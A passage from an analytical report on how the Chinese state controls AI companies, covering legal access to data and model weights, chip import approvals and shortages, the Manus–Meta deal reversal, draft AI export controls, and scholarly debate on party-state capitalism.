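Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote a detailed reply to Zhong Lun in March 2019. The blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* quotes him as saying he did not find the opinion convincing. His main objection is that even a narrow law gives a Chinese company little protection, because no independent court could rule in its favour if the leadership insists on something. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that largely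 supported Huawei's position, so legal specialists outside China were also divided.

Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, founded the website China Law Translate (The Wire China, *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China's AI Industry*, 2025). He has argued that foreigners exaggerate the importance of Article 7 of the intelligence law, which he considers a general statement of duty. But he does not find this reassuring, because officials who wanted a company's data could get it without Article 7. On this view, repealing the law would not make Chinese companies safer to deal with.

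The Shi Tao case supports Clarke and Daum, since police got the information 13 years before the intelligence law existed. The credit dispute also supports them, because the central bank won without a statute requiring Ant to share its data with other lenders. Still, legal wording probably matters in lesser cases. A company can use it to turn away a county official who asks without approval, and Ant kept its data from Baihang while the central bank was only asking. The absence of independent courts matters most when the central leadership badly wants something.

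### Weights, training data and chatbot conversations

Chatbot conversations are the easiest AI data for officials to demand because they resemble the messages and search records that police already request. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to protect what users type and forbid them to share it unlawfully, but giving it to police who request it under the Data Security Law is lawful. Providers that catch someone using their service for illegal activity must also keep records and report it. DeepSeek stores its users' conversations on servers in China, so Chinese police can also demand the conversations of foreigners who use its app. DeepSeek never receives what people type when they run the downloaded model on their own computers, so police cannot demand it from the company.

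Article 19 of the 2023 measures gives officials a separate way to examine training data. A provider under inspection must explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how staff labelled it, and give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. This duty, like the licence, covers only services for the public, but the police and intelligence laws also apply to a laboratory that has not launched a model.

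None of the three laws mentions model weights, but the Data Security Law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which is broad enough to include them. State security officers could therefore demand a copy if they claimed a national security need, and Article 16 of the intelligence law might also cover the files. It is much less clear whether they could then run the model for their own purposes. Article 17's list of what officers may requisition includes neither data nor software. The laws also set no price for a copy of a model that cost billions of yuan to develop, although Article 25 of the intelligence law promises compensation for property losses that result from helping.

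These laws also do not require a developer to tell intelligence officers that it has trained a dangerous or unusually capable model. Officers can demand only what they know to ask for, and if they asked for "all your models", they would still need engineers to explain what each one can do.

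## State control of which chips AI firms get

A Chinese company that wants to buy Nvidia's H200, an American chip for training AI models, has to tell the government how many it needs and why. This gives officials some information about the company's plans before it trains a model, which the data laws don't require. Officials can also refuse the request. This gives them power over AI developers that they don't have over shopping sites, which can run on ordinary servers.

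### How many chips a model takes

Training a model is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the number of chips decides how long it takes:

days of training = total calculations ÷ (number of chips × calculations per chip per day)

The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* cites a mainland media estimate that training a model with 2 trillion parameters (weights) would take about 30,000 Nvidia H200 chips, or 15,000 of the newer B200s. A company with 10,000 H200s would need about three times as long. If, hypothetically, the larger cluster took three months, the smaller one would take nine, and competitors might release a better model in the meantime. The company could instead train a smaller model.

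When officials refuse a developer new chips, it can keep using the ones it has, so the shortage slows it down without stopping it. The refusal still hurts because each generation of models needs more computing power than the last, and the same chips must also answer users' questions, a task engineers call inference.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia made the H20, a weaker chip, to sell to China under American export controls. Washington blocked sales in the spring of 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip. State media then called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and officials barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

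Security may not have been China's main reason for discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. According to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, found this insulting. They said regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips while raising security doubts in public, and that Ding had warned big AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor.

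In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25% cut. This time Beijing held up the sales. By March 2026 Chinese officials had approved the chip in principle, but nobody knew when it could enter the country, according to a Reuters report relayed in UDN's *NVIDIA乾瞪眼…傳華為新晶片獲陸科技大廠青睞 今年估出貨75萬顆*. In May Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from the H200 in China.

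Officials relented in July and told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reports that each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. The NDRC, the planning ministry, approved every purchase individually. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to two unnamed people cited by the Financial Times.

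Regulators wanted most of the other licensed chips to stay off the mainland and steered buyers to Hong Kong, which was close to a refusal because the city is short of data-centre capacity. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculates that 100,000 H200s need about 125 megawatts of power, while all of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581. The 500,000 chips Nvidia was holding, mainly for Chinese customers, would have needed more than that total. A group of data centres meant to relieve the shortage will not open until 2029.

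Ten thousand H200s can still train a capable model. Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of that size to those used to train GPT-4-generation models, and notes that American labs now use more than 100,000 chips.

### How many chips Washington licensed

Reports of the American licences differ, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
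| 75,000 per company | Reuters | H200s that each approved company may buy |
| Up to 100,000 per company | Financial Times | The same |
| Over 400,000 | Tom's Hardware | H200s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together had approval to buy in January 2026 |
| Nearly 880,000 | US licensing records | Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers, December 2025 to May 2026 |

Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* gives both per-company figures without choosing between them. The licensing records, which a House of Representatives committee published in November 2026, are better evidence. They show that Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, which matches Reuters' figure, but Tencent got 150,000. Korea JoongAng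 Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* adds 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The allowance therefore varied by company. Washington approved about ten buyers, for an average of around 88,000 chips each, so both press figures are reasonable approximations.

The figure of 400,000 is harder to explain. ByteDance would have needed at least 175,000 chips for the three companies to reach that total under American licences. The figure may instead be the number of chips Beijing approved in principle, which would fit the Reuters report from March.

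These are all permissions, but few of the chips reached the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in, according to unnamed people cited by Reuters and relayed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, less than the roughly $6,900 Huawei planned to charge for its own new chip, so customers had probably not paid for most of them.

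On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University pointed out that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Liang's 16,000 Huawei chips

The best-known account of China's own chip supply comes from a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors, which spread online in July 2026. The news site Jiemian printed long extracts. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and the finance site Gelonghui warns readers of this in the version it published.

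According to the transcript, Liang said on 20 May that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but had got 16,000. He estimated that four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips matched one recent Nvidia chip. UDN's *陸國產AI晶片落後美兩年 DeepSeek梁文鋒：卡在產能不夠* reports that his 16,000 were therefore equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips, too few to train DeepSeek's next model but enough to get Huawei's software working properly.

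The estimate in The Standard rates Huawei's chips higher, counting two Ascend 950s as equal to one B200. By that estimate, 30,000 Ascend 950s would train a 2-trillion-parameter model, and DeepSeek already had about half that number. By Liang's ratio, the same model would take 60,000, and DeepSeek had about a quarter of them. Liang was also describing a larger model, one that could match OpenAI's best.

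Huawei planned to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, including 750,000 of the 950 series, according to the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Liang asked for more than a quarter of the 950s for DeepSeek and got about 2%. Any supplier with hundreds of customers might have refused such a large request, so the small allocation is not evidence that officials were holding DeepSeek back.

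DeepSeek apparently could not get chips sooner by paying more, which suggests that someone was choosing who got them first. Liang said he would happily pay twice the price, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026). The same article quotes Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the chipmaker SMIC, as saying that SMIC allocates scarce capacity according to past commitments between it and its customers. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China's factories met only 8% of domestic demand for advanced chip wafers in 2025.

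No public source shows officials setting Huawei's quotas. In a September interview published by Huxiu, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters that the company was selling every chip it could make and serving domestic customers first. He said Chinese laboratories were choosing Ascend chips for commercial reasons. Still, officials have several ways to influence who gets chips first. The state owns much of SMIC, and Huawei depends on the state's goodwill at least as much as its customers do. If officials complained privately to Huawei about a developer, there would be no public record of it.

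Officials have pressed developers to buy from Huawei. They encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology, but the company failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and delayed the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. It was still training on Nvidia chips in September 2026, and reportedly got some of them through unofficial channels, according to UDN's *DeepSeek模型訓練押注華為 最快Q4交付新一代晶片*. Founder Liang Wenfeng nevertheless told investors that training on domestic chips was one of the company's biggest bets and "must succeed".

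The state also subsidises computing. Shanghai and other cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power, and some provinces have offered cheap electricity to data centres that run on Chinese chips. These subsidies do more for start-ups that rent a few hundred chips than for a laboratory that needs tens of thousands. State-funded centres may not use foreign chips, so the companies that rent from them also add to demand for chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitors. In the transcript, Liang says the government will not give him a cent, but the national AI fund bought a small stake in DeepSeek a few weeks later.

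Liang also complained that China spreads its resources over too many developers, and predicted that three or four would survive. The Party may see an advantage in this spread, because if several laboratories each get 10,000 chips, all of them can keep competing and none gets so far ahead that the state depends on it. Whether officials intend this is unknown, since a government that only wanted to be fair, or to avoid betting on one company, would share out chips in the same way.

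### What Washington controls

Chinese developers got around both governments' restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. American officials had advised that their export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The rule that took effect on 19 November reversed this position, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

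A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence if it uses advanced American chips to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing. Washington measures the amount in total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of calculations per second × length of each number in bits

The limit is 12 million. An H100, the chip on which the H200 is based, counts for roughly 16,000 because it does about 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, which is also Reuters' figure. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent if each counts for around 36,000. A frontier model takes far more chips than either number. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until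 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The rule hurts Moonshot AI most directly, because it rents its computing and prefers overseas providers. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. One person familiar with its operations expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Moonshot is looking for computing in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, according to The Business Times.

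The American crackdown on distillation had already helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 model, and the rule could now push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation slows the smaller updates between flagship models, while losing rented computing hurts the long training runs needed to build the flagships. Z.ai has also been working with Huawei, which gives it a limited alternative.

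| Where the computing comes from | What Washington can do | What Beijing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips imported to the mainland | Refuse the export licence | Refuse the NDRC approval |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Refuse the data centre a licence | Put pressure on the company that rents them |
| Huawei and other Chinese chips | Restrict the tools and foreign factories that make them | Influence SMIC, Huawei and the buyers |
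| Chips a company already has in China | Very little | Seize them or close the data centre |

Washington's rule makes Chinese developers more dependent on Beijing. In Emerson's terms, they have lost another supplier, so whoever controls the remaining ones has more power over them. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money to them, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year.

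The largest platforms are trying to avoid depending on Huawei alone. Alibaba designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head, ByteDance designs its own, and Tencent backs the chip designer Enflame. But these designers need outside factories to make their chips. The American rule also tightened controls on foreign factories, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. That leaves them with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot make enough chips.

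### Obedience or self-reliance

Most of the evidence suggests that Beijing restricted Nvidia chips to build up a Chinese chip industry. Liang argued that domestic chips would struggle to win customers if companies could freely buy Nvidia's. Beijing held up H200s for both favoured and unfavoured companies. ByteDance, which sent nobody to Xi's 2025 meeting with entrepreneurs, was among the first to receive them, while DeepSeek, whose founder attended, was still short of chips. Nobody has documented a case in which officials denied a company chips as a punishment.

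Beijing also defended its companies' access to overseas computing that it could not switch off. When a US rule closed off that access, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", and the commerce ministry promised countermeasures. A government mainly interested in controlling AI developers might have welcomed the rule.

Chip approvals can give the state leverage over AI firms even if the NDRC set them up only to protect Huawei. If Moonshot needs 10,000 imported chips and the NDRC can refuse them without explanation, Moonshot has a reason to avoid annoying officials. Unlike the chatbot licence, this leverage also works on a developer that sells mainly abroad.

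The shortage also means that the state loses little by carrying out a threat to withhold chips. A fine takes money out of a company that the state wants to grow, but chips refused to one developer can go to another. For example, if six laboratories each received 10,000 chips and officials cut one off, the other five could get 2,000 more each, and the country would have as much computing power as before. The state's loss, C in the condition C < B, would then be mostly that laboratory's talent and ideas. This works only while the laboratories are of similar quality, because punishing a clear leader would slow work on the country's best model.

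The aim has more effect on whether companies expect the threat. A developer that believes the NDRC cares only about chip factories will not expect to lose its allocation over a censored answer or a disloyal remark, so its estimate of q will be low, though one publicised refusal would raise it.

Companies also have ways to evade control. Banned chips worth $1 billion entered China in about three months in 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reported that researchers have since found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. They can identify the type of chip but not the country it was in, so some developers may have rented the chips legally abroad.

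Smuggling lets a company evade both the NDRC's and Washington's chip controls, but it gives Chinese officials another way to hurt the company. Importing undeclared chips breaks Chinese customs law, so a developer that trains on smuggled chips depends on officials continuing to overlook the smuggling, much as the platforms depend on Beijing tolerating their offshore structures.

Beijing made concessions when the shortage became severe. It let in some H200s in the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3, and analysts quoted by Feng saw this as a way to ease the training bottleneck while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Officials have also signalled that they may let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip for professional computers, according to two people cited in Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. But officials kept most of the H200s out even as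 the companies ran short, which suggests that the companies' need for chips gave them little power over the decision.

The state's hold over chips will weaken if its industrial policy succeeds. Xu expects supply to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide and perhaps later in China. After that, a developer in Liang's position could order 200,000 chips and expect to get them. Officials could still stop deliveries from factories in China, but they would have to do it openly, because a shortage would no longer explain it.

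## Limits on moving companies, models and people abroad

A founder who cannot get chips or a licence in China could move the business to a country that offers both. Most of the state's other controls work only on a firm that stays. The CAC's licence matters to a company with Chinese users, a golden share binds one Chinese subsidiary, and police can copy files only from servers they can reach. Moving abroad therefore reduces the loss that officials can impose, which is D in the condition q × D > G. To prevent this, Beijing limits company sales, technology exports and people's travel, and it has used these limits most forcefully against the AI start-up Manus.

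### How Manus left and came back

Xiao Hong had been building software in Wuhan since about 2015. In 2022 he and his team set up Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company whose engineers developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company of the same name followed around 2023. This history comes from a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis, published by the legal directory Chambers, that separates official records from press reports.

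Manus launched in March 2025 and raised $75 million that spring in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture firm. In July it shut its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. According to DW, the move let it avoid both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Moving was easier for Manus than it would be for DeepSeek, because Manus's agent runs on Western models and the company had no large model of its own.

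On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would stop operating in China. Beijing would then have had no licence to withdraw and no shareholder to pressure.

On 8 January the commerce ministry said it would assess whether Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. The NDRC and the antitrust regulator also reviewed the deal, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta completed the purchase anyway and began building Manus's technology into its products.

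Accounts of what happened to the founders in March differ. The Financial Times reported that China had restricted two co-founders from leaving, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. As Chambers summarises it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave for the time being, without a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. The two press accounts may describe the same event, since a founder whom officials have told to stay would have little reason to try to leave. Under the 2012 law on entry and exit, officials can formally stop a citizen who is a criminal suspect, or whose departure they think may endanger national security, but they don't have to choose a ground when they give informal advice.

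The NDRC's security review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus on 27 April and told the parties to cancel it, according to CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to undo a cross-border AI deal. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that the order was mainly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a Xi-Trump summit, because completed deals are hard to unwind.

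Meta still obeyed. By 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August Manus confirmed the separation. It told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since 29 December, though they could back it up and restore it two days later (China Daily, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). On 1 September Manus announced that it was formally independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it.

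### Who owns Manus now

Former investors including Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale, did not take part. Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, according to one person close to Manus cited by Caixin. The three investors then joined the October round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026). That round will have changed everyone's stakes, so Tencent may no longer be the largest shareholder.

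Chinese rules require the parties to a prohibited deal to restore the situation that existed before it. But when the sale of Manus was undone, Tencent, a Chinese company, replaced an American fund among its owners. Officials can put pressure on Tencent in many ways, so they probably have more influence over Manus than they did before the sale, although no report shows that they chose the buyers. In June, Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times.

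The founders lost far less than Jack Ma did after his speech. They kept their jobs and raised more than half a billion dollars within six months of the order. The case should therefore worry foreign buyers more than founders, because Meta spent months integrating a company and then had to separate it.

### On what ground Beijing reached a Singapore company

The only law that officials have confirmed using is the one on security reviews of foreign investment. The NDRC published no reasons and named no party, so the argument has to be reconstructed. Chambers does it roughly like this:

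1. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly".
2. The review rules cover key technologies and important internet services when a foreigner gains actual control of the business.
3. Manus began in China, and its founder still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.
4. The NDRC prohibited the purchase of the Manus "project", a word that can cover the technology and the team wherever the shares are registered.
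5. Meta's purchase would have put that project under foreign control, so the NDRC could prohibit it and order the parties to reverse it.

The third step is the weakest, because nobody has said how much history in China makes a company Chinese, or how long that status lasts. The other rules that the commerce ministry mentioned in January may not have applied. The existing export catalogue, for example, restricts AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Courts will not settle these questions, because the law makes security review decisions final.

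The US government made a comparable claim when it forced ByteDance to give up most of TikTok's American business. But TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States, Congress published its reasons, and the Supreme Court heard ByteDance's challenge.

A Chinese order has no automatic force in Singapore or California. The NDRC's order worked because the people who had to carry it out had something to lose in China. Two founders were in the country, and several of the former investors do most of their business there. Meta has no social network in mainland China, but it earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisers based in the country. A buyer with no Chinese revenue could more easily have ignored the order if the founders had stayed outside China.

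### The export catalogue and TikTok's algorithm

The commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American assets, the ministries added content-recommendation technology to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok together with its algorithm.

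The dispute lasted more than five years. In September 2025 Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, said the outline agreement provided for licensing the algorithm, which is different from selling it. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with American investors holding a majority and ByteDance keeping 19.9%. The outcome is weak evidence that the catalogue can make a company act against its will, because ByteDance did not want to sell the algorithm either. But the catalogue entry did mean that Washington could not get the algorithm by pressuring ByteDance alone.

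### The October 2026 draft on AI

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. They would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The main entries, as set out in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), are these:

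| Technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Ban |
| High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Ban |
| AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack such systems | Ban |
| Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Licence |
| Weights, source code and architecture of the largest or strongest models | Licence |
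| Agent technology for planning, using tools or working with other agents, above set performance levels | Licence |
| Methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, above set performance levels | Licence |

A model counts as one of the largest or strongest if it meets any one of three tests. Its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten on certain capabilities. An H200 chip does about 10^15 calculations a second, so a cluster of 10,000 would reach the first threshold in

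10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

at full speed, and would take longer in practice. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size test as applying to models that are also trained on important data, but both law firms treat these as separate entries. It names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models with at least 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion, so the licence could soon cover most Chinese flagships.

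A developer would need no licence to sell foreign customers online access to a model, even a restricted one, because the weights stay on the developer's machines. Installing the same model in a foreign data centre would count as an export. That could affect Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud. A Chinese company that uses its own data centres abroad could get a licence automatically.

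The draft also exempts AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A developer about to publish a model that meets one of the thresholds could apply for an automatic licence. Officials would then know about the release beforehand, which the CAC's register does not guarantee. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised shortcuts as already in force.

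The commerce ministry says the controls would prevent attacks on critical systems and keep AI under human control. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), gives a more commercial reason, saying the catalogue stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. His reason better fits the entries on chip design and large clusters, which are of little use for hacking.

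The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But one part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or let a foreign entity take control of technology in China. Manus would probably have had to register under the last of these rules when it moved to Singapore, if its agent met the performance thresholds.

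On 22 October a social media account affiliated with state television wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, along with the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use abroad. The post, reported by The Business Times, was written to defend the policy, so it is not neutral evidence. If it is accurate, the two companies completed the process in under a week, and Beijing is for now using the rule to monitor exports more than to block them.

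### Foreign money, listings and travel

In April 2026 the NDRC said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. This is not a general ban, and foreigners can buy Z.ai and MiniMax shares in Hong Kong, but the closer review adds a risk for any fund that wants a large stake or a board seat.

Since 2023, published rules have required Chinese companies that list abroad to file with the securities regulator. Officials can bar a listing if they find that it threatens national security. Registering in the Cayman Islands or Singapore doesn't exempt a company. The regulator treats a company as Chinese if mainland businesses supply more than half of its revenue, profit or assets and it either does most of its business in China or has senior managers who are mostly Chinese citizens or residents. Officials applied similar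 reasoning to Manus in 2026.

The evidence on researchers' travel is thinner and comes from unnamed people. The Wall Street Journal reported around the start of March 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets or be detained by American officials as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway were supposed to report their plans first. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that the company's parent held their passports. Neither report describes a law that applies to AI researchers in general. If the reports are right, officials are relying on employers to keep people in the country, which can attract less attention than using the border police.

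### What the limits cannot stop

Officials cannot recall published weights, so the export licence can control only a developer's next release. That control still matters because a model released today will lag well behind the frontier within a year. Publishing weights also does not free a model's developers from party control. Liang Wenfeng and his engineers remain in China, even though DeepSeek's models run all over the world.

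Customs officers cannot inspect the knowledge an engineer takes to a new job abroad. The state can stop a few dozen famous researchers from leaving, but stopping every capable graduate would make the best students less willing to work in Chinese AI.

Founders can also start abroad. If a Chinese citizen sets up in Singapore, hires there and never runs a Chinese company, the argument used against Manus would not apply, because no part of the business began in China. Officials could only pressure the founder personally, through relatives or property at home. The founder would give up the advantages Chambers lists for starting in China, such as cheaper engineers, plentiful data and cheap electricity. But Washington's November rule on overseas computing applies to companies with headquarters in China, so a founder who starts elsewhere may find it easier to rent Nvidia chips.

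## How independent are Chinese technology firms?

Most Chinese founders never try to leave, so their independence depends on what they can do at home. Some scholars think large private firms have partly become extensions of the Party-state. Others point out that these firms choose their own products, undercut each other's prices and sometimes get ministries to change a rule.

### The case for party-state capitalism

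Under state capitalism the government owns many large companies, alongside markets and private firms, and uses them mainly to create wealth. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that China began to leave this model in the late 2000s. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The Party now puts political control over firms, and the management of risk, ahead of fast growth.
2. It has found ways to direct companies that it does not own.
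3. A company's legal status as private therefore says little about whether it will act for the Party.

Rithmire (2020) names three signs of the change: the Party-state's encroachment on markets, the blending of state and private ownership, and politicised dealings with foreign capital.

The Party and the state have encroached on private firms through Party organisations inside them, golden shares and state investment funds. During the 2015 stock market crash, the securities regulator arranged for state funds to buy more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares between June and September. State funds usually took less than 3% of a private company, too little to outvote a founder. Researchers find it hard to tell how often Party branches or small state shareholders change a company's decisions.

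Beyond their ownership ties to the state, private companies also do some of its work. During the pandemic, Alipay and WeChat ran the health codes that people had to show to enter shops, offices and trains. Alibaba paid for rural roads and trained villagers and officials to sell online. Country Garden, a property developer, sent "poverty alleviation cadres" to live in villages, much as the Party does. Alibaba's rural work also brought it customers, so some of these efforts reflect shared interests as much as obedience.

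The clearest evidence of political pressure comes from foreign companies. From 2017 to 2021 more than two dozen of them apologised for offences such as listing Taiwan as a country on a website. State television stopped showing American basketball in 2019 after one team's manager tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. The Party could punish these companies only by limiting their business in China, and that was enough to get apologies. But a company loses little by apologising, so these cases don't show that it would give up something valuable.

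In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai limit their claim to large companies that work in strategic sectors, such as technology and communications, or make products with military uses. They argue that the Party's methods alarmed other governments, which then restricted Chinese companies.

Rithmire also acknowledges "deficits in the party-state's hold over capital". One example is China Minsheng Investment Group, which more than 50 private companies founded in 2014 with the premier's blessing. It ran up over $45 billion of debt within five years, and the government had to rescue it.

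### Why ownership may say little

In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng compared large state and private Chinese firms and found them much alike in market dominance, subsidies, closeness to officials and willingness to carry out policy. They argue that any Chinese firm needs favours from the state to become large, whoever owns it. They found that the founder or controller of 95 of the top 100 private firms, and of eight of the top ten internet firms, had belonged to a Party or state body, such as a people's congress.

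That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Officials often give such seats to people who are already rich, so a seat may be a result of success. The count also doesn't show how much firms influence officials, or officials influence firms. Milhaupt and Zheng think that firms capture officials as well as serve them. Their account explains how firms grow large better than it explains what happens when the leadership turns against one, since Ant's connections didn't save its listing.

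### What the ownership figures measure

If the Party were taking over the economy by buying companies, the private share of big business should have fallen. *The private sector advances in China* (Huang and Véron, 2022) tests this on the 100 most valuable listed Chinese companies, including those listed abroad. It classifies a company as private if the state owns less than 10% of it, state-owned if the state owns more than half, and mixed if the stake is in between.

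| Date | Private share of the top 100's market value |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 8% |
| Mid-2021 (peak) | 55.4% |
| End of 2021 | 48% |
| End of 2022 | 42.8% |
| Mid-2024 (low) | 33.5% |
| End of 2025 | 40% |

The figure for 2022 comes from Caixin's *Chart of the Day* (2023), and those for the peak, the low and 2025 come from a report in the South China Morning Post, a newspaper that Alibaba owns. According to the update quoted there, the three-year fall was not a permanent reversal. Consumer brands such as the toymaker Pop Mart and hardware makers such as Eoptolink helped the recovery.

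These shares move with stock prices even when ownership doesn't change. In a hypothetical example where private companies are worth 50 and the others 50, a 40% fall in private companies' stock prices cuts their share from 50% to 37.5% (30 out of 80), although the state has bought nothing. The platform campaign probably caused part of the fall after mid-2021, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the private share kept falling until mid-2024, about a year and a half after the campaign ended.

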